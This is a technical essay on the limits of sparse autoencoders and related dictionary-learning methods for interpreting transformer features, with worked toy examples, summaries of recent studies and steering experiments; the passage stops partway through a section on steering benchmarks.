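# Limits of sparse dictionary learning for explaining how transformer features form and what they do

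## Transformers, features and sparse dictionaries

Sparse dictionary learning breaks the internal activity of a neural network into simpler parts. At any point inside a language model, each word of the input has a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The technique rewrites that vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned set, the dictionary, which may hold thousands or millions of directions. Many of these respond to something a person can name, such as text in a particular language. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, the effort to recover the algorithms a network has learned. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) call it the field's most popular way of taking a network apart without deciding beforehand which properties to look for.

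A dictionary of this kind lists features at one place in the network. It doesn't explain how the network formed them or what later layers do with them. Understanding why requires a rough picture of the transformer, the architecture behind current language models.

### Inside one layer

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. This vector starts the residual stream at the token's position. Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each part takes in the current vector through a linear map (a matrix multiplication) and adds its result back to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

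The vector at any depth is therefore the starting vector plus the outputs of everything before it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes two consequences. Whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers, unless one of them adds its negative. The stream's coordinates also have no special status. If the whole space is rotated, and every matrix that touches it is rotated to match, the model behaves exactly as before, so there is no reason to expect an individual coordinate to mean anything.

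Attention carries information between positions through several heads working in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector $x_i$ at each position by three matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. For position $i$, it takes the dot product of $q_i$ with the key of every position up to $i$, and a softmax turns these dot products into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. The head then adds $W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$ to the stream at position $i$, where $W_O$ is its output matrix.

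Queries and keys thus determine where a position takes information from, while values and the output matrix determine what information is moved. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. The query–key match puts the head's weight on the "Sally" that followed the first "Aunt", and the values and output matrix copy "Sally" to the current position. The head's output is a linear function of the stream if the weights $A_{ij}$ are held fixed, but the weights depend nonlinearly on the stream.

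The MLP works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the stream's coordinates, adds a constant and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The neuron then multiplies its fixed output vector by the result and adds it to the stream. A typical MLP has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, there are a hundred times as many neurons upstream as the stream has dimensions, and about as many again downstream. The stream has to carry information between these two groups.

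### Features and superposition

Trying to interpret an MLP one neuron at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and describes one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons that respond to unrelated inputs like these are called polysemantic.

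The usual explanation starts from the linear representation hypothesis: a feature, meaning a property of the input that the model itself represents, corresponds to a direction in activation space and need not line up with any neuron. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, write it as

$$h(x) \approx \sum_j \rho_j(x)\, w_j$$

where $h(x)$ is the activation vector for input $x$, $w_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $\rho_j(x)$ is the degree to which the input has the property. Properties that occur together add up, and a stronger property contributes a longer vector. Sharkey and colleagues separate a weak version of the hypothesis (some concepts work this way), which has good support, from a strong one (all of them do), which experiments have shown to be false for some models. Days of the week and months are a well-known awkward case, since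 language models lay them out on circles, and a circle takes two dimensions.

The other half of the explanation is superposition, the representation of more features than there are dimensions. A space of $m$ dimensions can have at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions. Any more must overlap, so reading out one feature also picks up some of the others. This is tolerable if most features are absent most of the time. In the smallest case that Shi and colleagues work through, two features share a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$, and each feature equals 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. ReLU$(h)$ then recovers $f_1$ and ReLU$(-h)$ recovers $f_2$, except when both features are present, which happens with probability $p^2$. At $p = 1\%$ this readout captures about 99% of each feature's variance. A linear readout captures at most 50%, however rare the features are.

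Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, though. If two features lie along perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features even though the features do not overlap. Bricken and colleagues showed that polysemantic neurons can also arise from training in a model without superposition. Suppose a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally likely, mutually exclusive features that each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for two, the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so training favours the neuron with two meanings. This argument, along with failed attempts to build models with less polysemanticity, persuaded them to stop trying to prevent it by design and to look for features after training instead.

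### The sparse autoencoder

If activation vectors are sums of a few directions from a large unknown set, one can try to learn the set from many examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does so with a small two-layer network:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Here $x$ is an activation vector from the model and $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, one unit of the dictionary, and there are usually many more latents than entries in $x$. (Many papers call these units features too. The separate word keeps the unit apart from the property of the model that it may or may not match.) Row $i$ of $W_{enc}$ determines when latent $i$ switches on, and column $i$ of $W_{dec}$ is the direction it contributes. Training adjusts the matrices and biases to minimise, averaged over many tokens,

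$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with total latent activity and so pushes most latents to zero on any given token. The columns of $W_{dec}$ usually have a fixed length of one, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty toward zero by pairing tiny activations with very long columns.

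Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from their 512 neurons, and looked most closely at one with 4,096 latents. They deliberately kept the encoder simple. Classical dictionary learning methods run an iterative search for every input, and the team worried that such a search might find features that the model itself could not use, since it does far less computation per step.

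Shi and colleagues analyse an arrangement of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart: $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$. A small example of the arithmetic uses these directions as both the encoder rows and the decoder columns, with all biases at zero.

| Features present | $x$ | $W_{enc}\,x$ | $z$ | $\hat{x}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 at strength 2 | (2, 0) | (2, −1, −1) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) |
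| Feature 1 at 2, feature 2 at 1 | (1.5, 0.87) | (1.5, 0, −1.5) | (1.5, 0, 0) | (1.5, 0) |
| All three at strength 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) |

When one feature is present, ReLU removes the interference and the reconstruction is exact. When two are present, the description omits feature 2 and underestimates feature 1, giving a squared error of 0.75. When all three are present, their directions cancel, and no method could distinguish the result from that of an empty input.

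The L1 penalty also shrinks the active latents. With $\lambda = 0.1$ in the first row, lowering $z_1$ from 2 to 1.95 adds 0.0025 of squared error but reduces the penalty by 0.005, so training settles on a value that is slightly too small. Later designs avoid this shrinkage. A TopK SAE has no L1 term and keeps only the $k$ largest latents on each token, while a JumpReLU SAE gives each latent a learned threshold and penalises the number of active latents, whatever their size.

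### Measures of sparsity and reconstruction

Two numbers summarise most dictionaries. L0 is the average number of latents active per token. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the average squared error divided by the variance of the activations:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

with $\bar{x}$ the mean activation. Suppose the miniature SAE meets four tokens, one for each feature alone at strength 2 and one with the mixture in the table's second row. L0 is then 1, and FVU is 0.75/14.25, about 5%. A score of 95% explained looks good for a dictionary that missed one of the five feature occurrences entirely.

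The score can overstate an SAE's quality far more in real models. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, report that a few enormous activation values in many language models can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well scores well whatever else it misses. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. The size of the distortion depends on the model and on how researchers prepare the activations. For Gemma Scope 2, a public set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, FVU outside the dominant direction is about twice the overall FVU.

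Researchers can also replace $x$ with $\hat{x}$, run the rest of the model, and measure how much worse it predicts text. Dictionaries from 2024 had large errors by this test. Sharkey and colleagues report that GPT-4, with a 16-million-latent dictionary inserted, predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

### Labels from activating text

Training produces latents that have numbers but no names. To label one, researchers run the model over a large body of text, collect the passages on which the latent is most active, and look for what these have in common. Each layer has tens of thousands of latents, so a language model has to do this last step. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes showing a strong model the activating passages and asking it for a short description of the shared pattern. A sensible check is to predict from the description alone how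 active the latent will be on fresh text, then compare the prediction with its actual activity.

A label of this kind is a hypothesis about a correlation, and it deserves some suspicion. People also find plausible themes in the top passages for arbitrary directions, and the theme can depend on the text searched. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment on the language model BERT in which annotators gave the same directions very different meanings when the passages came from different datasets.

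### From one layer to whole model families

In 2023, researchers trained SAEs on small models. A year later, according to Shi and colleagues, they had trained dictionaries with 16 million latents on GPT-4 and 34 million on Claude 3 Sonnet, though only about 12 million of the Claude latents ever became active. Researchers choose the number of latents before training. The release notes of Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, warn that training 30 million latents would not show that 30 million features exist.

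Public sets now cover every layer of several model families. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds one for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models and compares it with four others:

| Set | Models | Sites in each layer | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output; also transcoders | TopK |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | Same as Llama Scope | JumpReLU |
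| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | Same as Llama Scope | JumpReLU |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3, Qwen3.5 | Residual stream | TopK |
| Qwen3-Instruct set | Qwen3, instruction-tuned | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output | JumpReLU |

Transcoders are dictionaries that predict an MLP's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. The Qwen Team's dictionaries have between 32,000 and 128,000 latents per layer, with 50 or 100 active on each token.

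### Three questions about a latent

A case from the Qwen Team shows how much a latent's label leaves unexplained. A Qwen3 model, prompted in English, began mixing Chinese into its answer. The team ranked the latents by their activity on the faulty answer and found one near the top that they interpreted as representing the Chinese language.

The activating passages show what this latent responds to, subject to the cautions above. Some combination of earlier tokens, attention heads and neurons pushed the stream in that direction when the prompt was in English, but the SAE receives only the finished vector, so it can't show how the model computed the latent's value. When the team suppressed the latent during generation, the Chinese text disappeared, so the direction affects the output. It is still unknown which later layers use it or how.

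By Bricken and colleagues' criteria, a useful decomposition has latents whose activating inputs and downstream effects both make sense and agree with each other. They also noted that SAE training doesn't use the downstream effects, so these can serve as an independent test. In a 2025 overview from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues distinguish decomposing a model's representations from decomposing its computations, and argue that the representations alone cannot explain how a model does things. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim, from the lowest, that something in the activations predicts the feature, to the highest, that an account in terms of features correctly predicts what happens under changes it was never fitted to.

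A feature can form in two senses. Within one forward pass, a single run of the model over a text, a feature forms when a layer combines what earlier layers left in the residual stream into something new. During training, a feature forms when the weights come to compute a property they did not compute before. Both senses matter here, and they call for different evidence. Transcoders help researchers study the forward pass because they imitate the step that an MLP performs. To study training, researchers need to compare checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model from successive stages. They do this using crosscoders, dictionaries that share one set of latents across all the copies.

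## What a dictionary of activations cannot show

An SAE learns only from activation vectors. Training minimises the average reconstruction error plus L1 penalty over $P$, the distribution of vectors that a model produces at one site as it runs over the training text. Both terms depend only on the vectors and the SAE's own weights, so the model's weights affect the result only through $P$. If two models produce the same vectors on the same text, the same dictionaries minimise the loss for both, even if the models compute the vectors differently or their later layers use them differently. Two training runs, one on each model, end in exactly the same dictionary if they start from the same SAE weights and use the data in the same order. Using a larger dictionary or replacing the L1 penalty with a TopK rule doesn't change this, because the loss still depends on the model only through the vectors.

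### Two networks, one dictionary

Suppose $x_1$ is 1 when a text is in French and 0 otherwise, and $x_2$ is 1 when it is about law and 0 otherwise. Two networks each combine these inputs into a single value $h$, and researchers train an SAE on $h$.

- Network A computes $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$.
- Network B computes $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$.

| $(x_1, x_2)$ | Network A | Network B |
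|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |

Network A uses one neuron, which adds the inputs and subtracts a threshold. Network B uses two, and the second cancels whatever part of $x_1$ exceeds $x_2$, so for nonnegative inputs the network returns the smaller input. On the four inputs that occur in training, both networks compute a logical AND. The SAE learns one latent for each network, and the label "French legal text" fits both latents equally well. If a later text has an unusually strong French signal, $x_1 = 2$, network A gives 2 and network B gives 1. Predicting the output requires knowing which network is in use, and the dictionary doesn't contain that information.

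The dictionary also can't show how later layers use $h$. Suppose a later layer multiplies $h$ by 3 and adds the result to the score for the next token "tribunal", while in a second copy of the network that weight is 0. Both copies have the same values of $h$, so they have the same dictionary. But deleting the latent from a French legal text lowers the score by 3 in the first copy and has no effect in the second.

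Many circuits are compatible with a dictionary trained on a single model. Researchers who study that model are therefore in the same position as someone who has $h$ and doesn't know whether it came from A or B, although no two large models will match as exactly as A and B do.

Conversely, one network can yield different dictionaries when the text distribution $P$ changes. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case in which SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally had no good latent for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-format text from the same model did. They consider this undesirable in a method that people first hoped would find the fundamental units of a network's computation.

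### An SAE on each side of an MLP

Training one SAE on an MLP's inputs and another on its outputs, then connecting the two sets of latents, does not help distinguish networks A and B. Both networks have the same four input pairs and the same four output values, so they share the same input dictionary and the same output dictionary.

With a real model, researchers also have the weights and can try to trace a latent through the MLP. Let $d_i$ be the decoder direction of latent $i$ on the input side, and let $e_j$ be the encoder row of latent $j$ on the output side. Neuron $k$ reads the stream with the vector $w_k$ and writes with the vector $o_k$. If the neurons use ReLU, a small increase in latent $i$ changes the input to latent $j$ at the rate

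$$\sum_{k \text{ switched on}} (e_j \cdot o_k)\,(w_k \cdot d_i)$$

The first difficulty is the number of terms. A latent's direction usually has some overlap with nearly every neuron, so each link between two latents is a sum of many small contributions. In GPT-2 small, two SAEs with 46,080 latents each would give about two billion pairs to examine, each with up to 3,072 terms, one for each neuron in an MLP.

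The sum also changes from one input to the next, since which neurons are on depends on every active latent. In the AND example, raising $x_1$ from 0 to 1 changes $h$ by 1 when $x_2$ is 1 and has no effect when $x_2$ is 0, so no single number describes the link from "French" to "French legal text". An average over many texts would depend on the texts used. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) describes researchers before transcoders as having to choose between unprincipled approximations through the nonlinearities and "attribution hell".

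Sharkey and colleagues note that sparse dictionary learning decomposes the input and output activations of a network's mechanisms, but not the mechanisms themselves. The mechanisms consist of the parameters, the nonlinearities and the rest of the architecture, which act on the activations. To learn about a mechanism from latents, researchers must do further analysis after training, which can take a great deal of labour or computation and can depend on the choice of data. In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) likewise argue that activation space captures the features that circuits extract but reveals little about the mechanisms that derived them. They decompose the parameters instead.

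### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

If a dictionary depends only on activations, some of what it contains may come from the text and not from anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training SAEs on transformers with random weights. They used Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers also published the weights from before training, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

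| Version | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Trained | The ordinary model |
| Step 0 | The model's weights before any training |
| Re-randomised, with embeddings | Random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix |
| Re-randomised, without embeddings | The same, except that the trained vectors for input and output tokens stay in place |
| Control | The trained model, but with a fresh random vector in place of the embedding each time a token occurs |

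The SAEs were TopK SAEs trained on 100 million tokens, with 64 latents for every dimension of the residual stream and 32 latents active on each token. For each SAE, Heap and colleagues drew 100 latents at random and had Llama 3.1 70B describe each one from the text that activated it. Llama then read passages with some tokens marked and judged from the description alone whether those tokens activated the latent. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that Llama ranks a correct marking above an incorrect one; guessing gives 0.5.

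Scores for the trained and randomised models were much closer to each other than to the control's across model sizes and layers. Standard measures such as explained variance were also broadly similar, and repeating part of the experiment with ten times as much training data gave similar results.

A random network can produce latents with good labels because each token enters it as the same vector every time, and random matrices rarely turn different vectors into identical ones. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one latent responds to "papers" and another to "trainers". A more general reason is that multiplying by a matrix preserves sparse structure. If the input is a sparse mixture $x = Dz$, with only a few nonzero entries in $z$, then multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, a mixture of the columns of $WD$ with the same sparse $z$. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues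 also found signs that random MLPs make their inputs look sparser, but they leave open which effect explains the results for transformers.

Their experiment found that trained and randomised models differ in how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens, although the scores did not show a difference. They measured this spread using entropy, which is zero for a latent that responds to a single token and grows with the spread. In trained models the entropy rises from layer to layer. For instance, a latent at layer 8 of the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model responds to words such as "Development" and "Authority" in passages on economic growth. In randomised models the entropy tends to stay low, and the latents with wide-ranging activity tend to have poor descriptions. Only the trained models have latents that respond to many different tokens and still fit their descriptions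 well.

A high average score is evidence that people can describe what activates the latents. But an untrained network can also produce a high score, so the score can't show that the model learned to compute the properties in the descriptions. Heap and colleagues don't conclude from this that SAEs fail to capture anything learned, and their entropy measurements would count against that conclusion.

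In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) roughly reversed this experiment, using a trained model and partly random dictionaries. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In some, they fixed the encoder or the decoder at random values. In others, they let each decoder direction move during training but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting direction at or above 0.8 (cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones).

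| Measure | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits to the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These dictionaries are only partly random. When one half of the SAE is fixed, the other half still learns. Under the 0.8 limit, a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach about 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point, which is a strong resemblance in a space of 2,304 dimensions. The experiment shows that scores on the usual benchmarks barely change when learning is severely restricted, but it doesn't show that learned directions are worthless.

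### Many dictionaries for the same activations

So far the argument has granted that an SAE at least describes the activations correctly. That isn't guaranteed either. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, analyse the case most favourable to the method, in which activations really are sparse sums of fixed feature directions $w_1, \dots, w_n$. When features are rare enough, the reconstruction loss is close to a sum over features that appear alone:

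$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}} = \sum_{d=1}^{n} M_d\, \| w_d - W_{dec}\,\sigma(W_{enc}\, w_d) \|^2$$

Here $\sigma$ is the SAE's activation function, and $M_d$ grows with how often feature $d$ appears alone and how strong it is. The loss is zero exactly when the SAE reconstructs every feature direction. With more latents than features, many choices of weights do this, and Tang and colleagues show that some of them recover none of the true features.

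A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Let the features be $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and give the SAE three latents with directions $(0.71, 0.71)$, $(0.71, -0.71)$ and $(-0.71, 0.71)$, again used for both encoder and decoder. Feature 1 activates the first two latents at 0.71 each, and their weighted directions sum to $(1, 0)$. Feature 2 activates the first and third at 0.71 each, which gives $(0, 1)$. Reconstruction is perfect, yet no latent matches a feature, and the first latent responds to both. The L1 penalty does help here, because it favors a correct dictionary, which has a total activity of 1 for each feature instead of 1.41.

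Training may also stop short of the best solution. Tang and colleagues give an example with the same two features and an SAE that allows one active latent at a time. The first latent responds to both features and outputs $(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2})$ for each, while the second never switches on. With $M_1 = M_2 = 1$, each feature contributes an error of ½, for a total loss of 1. Adjusting only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't lower the loss, so training can get stuck there. As long as the second latent stays dead, the loss would also be 1 if the first latent reconstructed feature 1 perfectly and ignored feature 2, so giving the latent a single meaning doesn't lower the loss. Tang and colleagues call such points spurious partial minima and prove that one exists for every division of features among latents that an encoder can produce, provided at least one latent is assigned several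 features.

However, the theory's approximation requires that on average no more than about one feature is active at a time, whereas SAEs for language models typically use dozens of active latents per token. Even the synthetic benchmark that accompanies the theory has up to ten active features on average. The proofs establish that bad solutions exist, but experiments are needed to determine how often training ends in one.

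Two experiments with known features found very different recovery rates. Tang and colleagues built activations from 1,000 features in 768 dimensions and counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a similarity above 0.95 with it. TopK SAEs, which fix the number of active latents for each token, and BatchTopK SAEs, which fix it over a whole batch, each recovered 85% of the features. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs recovered none at that threshold, and transcoders recovered 24%. Korznikov and colleagues packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with 20 active at a time, and gave the SAEs exactly 3,200 latents. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, even at a looser threshold of 0.8. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, every design explained about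 71% of the variance. TopK then recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs recovered between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

Crowding probably explains part of the gap, since Korznikov and colleagues had 32 features per dimension and Tang and colleagues had 1.3. Nobody knows this ratio for a language model. Tang and colleagues propose narrowing the choice of solutions by tying some latents to known feature directions. On their benchmark, this raised recovery by TopK SAEs from 84.9% to 87.6%, a modest gain given that some features must be known in advance.

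### Describing representations as a goal in itself

One could reply that SAEs were never meant to explain computation. Sharkey and colleagues present reverse engineering as breaking a network into parts, describing what the parts do, and then testing the descriptions. To explain how a network computes "French legal text", a researcher must first discover that the network represents it.

In an informal note, and with stated low confidence, Olah goes further and treats a dictionary's description of representations as valid on its own. In this view, latents are directions used to describe activations. If each latent has one meaning and together they account for the activations, they are a sound way to understand what the activations contain. The model's computation may be hard to follow in these terms, but "you won't be misled". Olah contrasts this with dictionaries that replace a computation,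 such as transcoders. These can have clear latents and low error but still compute their outputs differently from the model.

Olah's defence works well for networks A and B. The statement that $h$ is active on French legal text is true of both, and it misleads only someone who takes it as an account of how the network combines its inputs and uses it to predict the value at (2, 1). But the defence requires that the latents have single meanings and explain the activations, and the synthetic experiments show that an SAE can explain most of the variance without finding the features. Even the modest claim about contents therefore needs evidence beyond the reconstruction error and a list of plausible labels.

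### Bringing later layers into the loss

Another reply is to change the loss. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) argue that squared error is the wrong target because a direction can account for much of the variance in the activations but have little effect on the model's predictions. An SAE with a limited number of latents will then devote some of them to structure that the model hardly uses.

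Their end-to-end SAE doesn't have to reconstruct its input at all. During training, its output $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$ in the model, the remaining layers run as usual with their weights frozen, and the model arrives at a distribution $\hat{y}$ over next tokens. The loss compares this with the distribution $y$ from the unmodified model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{e2e} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi \sum_i |z_i|$$

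The KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. The parameter $\phi$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty.

This loss can distinguish the two copies of the network that read $h$ with weights 3 and 0. When the weight is 3, an SAE that drops $h$ changes the prediction, which raises the KL term. When the weight is 0, dropping $h$ leaves the KL term unchanged and lowers the sparsity penalty, so training pushes the latent for $h$ to zero.

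Braun and colleagues tested end-to-end SAEs mainly on GPT-2 small, starting training with 46,080 latents. At layer 6, end-to-end SAEs raised the model's prediction loss less than 45% as much as standard SAEs with the same number of active latents. The advantage was smaller at layer 10, where a standard SAE with 75 active latents raised the loss by 0.202 and an end-to-end one with 62 raised it by 0.131. Giving the standard SAEs more latents or twice as much data did not noticeably close the gap.

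With an SAE inserted, a model can produce the same output through different computations. The weights after the SAE are frozen, but a different vector can activate different neurons. Braun and colleagues found that, for the same increase in prediction loss, an end-to-end SAE moved later-layer activations much further from the original ones than a standard SAE did. Separate training runs also produced quite different latents, which suggests that many sets of directions can give the same predictions through different computations.

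To counter this, they added a term for the later layers. If the SAE sits at layer $l$ of a model with $L$ layers, and $a^{(k)}$ and $\hat{a}^{(k)}$ are the activations at layer $k$ without and with the SAE, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{e2e} + \frac{\beta}{L - l} \sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \| \hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)} \|^2$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of the new term. The table compares three SAEs at layer 6 that raise the prediction loss by similar amounts, from an original value of 3.139.

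| SAE | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Rise in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The version with the extra term keeps most of the reduction in latents, and its errors in the later layers are close to those of a standard SAE. Its latents are about as consistent across training runs as a standard SAE's. At comparable prediction loss, its latents received higher automated interpretability scores than standard ones at layers 2 and 6, with no significant difference at layer 10. Given Heap and colleagues' results, those scores deserve little weight. Training an end-to-end SAE takes 2 to 3.5 times as long as training a standard one.

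Braun and colleagues make an SAE's effect on the model's predictions part of its training target, whereas this effect used to be a test that training had not optimised for. They accept the usual worry that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They answer that an explanation should account for as much of the network's performance as possible, so it makes sense to optimise for that directly. Even so, a good score on this measure is no longer independent evidence for the dictionary.

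The end-to-end loss also adds no information about how the earlier layers compute their output, since those layers still affect training only through the vectors that reach the SAE. Networks A and B still get the same dictionary if the same later layers follow them. For the later layers, the loss rewards a set of latents for preserving the model's predictions on average over the training text. It doesn't show which heads or neurons read a given latent, or what they do with it on a particular prompt. Researchers have to change the latent and trace the effects to find that out.

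## Testing the effects of features by changing them

To find out what a model does with a latent, researchers change the latent's value, run the remaining layers and compare the outputs. The SAE stays fixed and supplies the latents to change. This method shows some things that activations alone don't, such as whether later layers use the "French legal text" latent at all.

### One latent and the output

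Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use a common procedure. They encode the activation $x$, record the SAE's error $x - \hat{x}$, set one latent to a chosen value $\alpha$, decode, and add the error back. The decoder is linear, so everything except the changed latent cancels:

$$x_{new} = x + (\alpha - z_i)\, d_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the latent's original value and $d_i$ its decoder direction. Researchers call the change ablation when $\alpha$ is zero and steering when $\alpha$ is well above the latent's usual range. Because the reconstruction error is added back, setting $\alpha = z_i$ reproduces the original activation exactly, so any difference in the output comes from changing this latent.

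Setting a latent to zero can put the residual stream in a state that rarely occurs in ordinary text. Some experiments therefore use mean ablation, which sets the latent to its average over comparable prompts. This removes what is specific to one prompt and keeps what the prompts share.

A small effect from removing a latent is hard to interpret. The model may not use the latent's direction, or the SAE may have split one feature among several similar latents, so the others still represent it after one is removed. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) addresses this splitting by starting from high-scoring latents and adding others that point in similar directions, since latents that share an effective feature can each score poorly on their own.

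Another check does not require running the model. The model turns its final vector into token scores by normalising it and multiplying by a fixed matrix. Applying the same two operations to $d_i$ gives a score for every token, and the highest-scoring tokens suggest what the latent promotes. This method, called the logit lens, leaves out everything that later layers do with the latent.

### Latents that track the input and latents that change the output

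A label based on activating text describes when a latent activates. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) tested whether latents also change what the model writes. The study sampled 100 latents from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and took the 20 tokens with the highest logit-lens scores for each latent. A latent's input score is the fraction of its most strongly activating tokens that are among these 20.

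For the output score, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and steered the latent strongly. They then took the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens, with probability $p$ and rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, and computed

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p, \qquad S_{out} = P_{steered} - P_{original}$$

On a neutral prompt, $P_{original}$ is close to zero, so an output score of 0.8 means that steering gives one of the latent's own tokens a probability of about 80%.

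A latent's input score and output score are rarely both high. In the first half of the layers, latents tend to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern reverses, and in between both scores are low. One latent at layer 8 has an input score of 0.82 for forms of the word "primary" and an output score of 0.000005. Another at layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81 for "hair". Steering the "hair" latent at a moderate strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess, but at a higher strength the model repeated "hair".

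A latent with a low output score can still affect what the model writes. When Arad and colleagues steered the "primary" latent strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as it might after reading the word "primary". Later layers evidently used the latent to produce a different word, which the score doesn't count. Early latents may often serve as inputs to further computation in this way.

Depth also affects how strongly researchers have to steer a latent. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), 2.7% of latents at layer 20 of a 9-billion-parameter model needed more than the largest strength tested, compared with 46% at layer 36. Latents near the output may promote their own tokens more directly but still need stronger steering, perhaps because the residual stream has accumulated more by then and a fixed addition changes it less.

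Selecting latents by output score made steering work better. Arad and colleagues counted how often the 20 tokens listed for each latent appeared in short steered texts. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text for all latents and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores above 0.9, while discarding latents at random made no significant difference. However, the score and the test use the same list of tokens, so some agreement between them is expected, and a benchmark with an outside judge is a harder test.

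### Steering compared with simple baselines

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests steering methods on 500 concepts at each of four sites in two Gemma 2 models, taken from the automatic labels of Gemma Scope latents. Each method steers the model toward a concept while the model answers everyday instructions. A language model then gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero, so a method can't score well by forcing the concept into nonsense.

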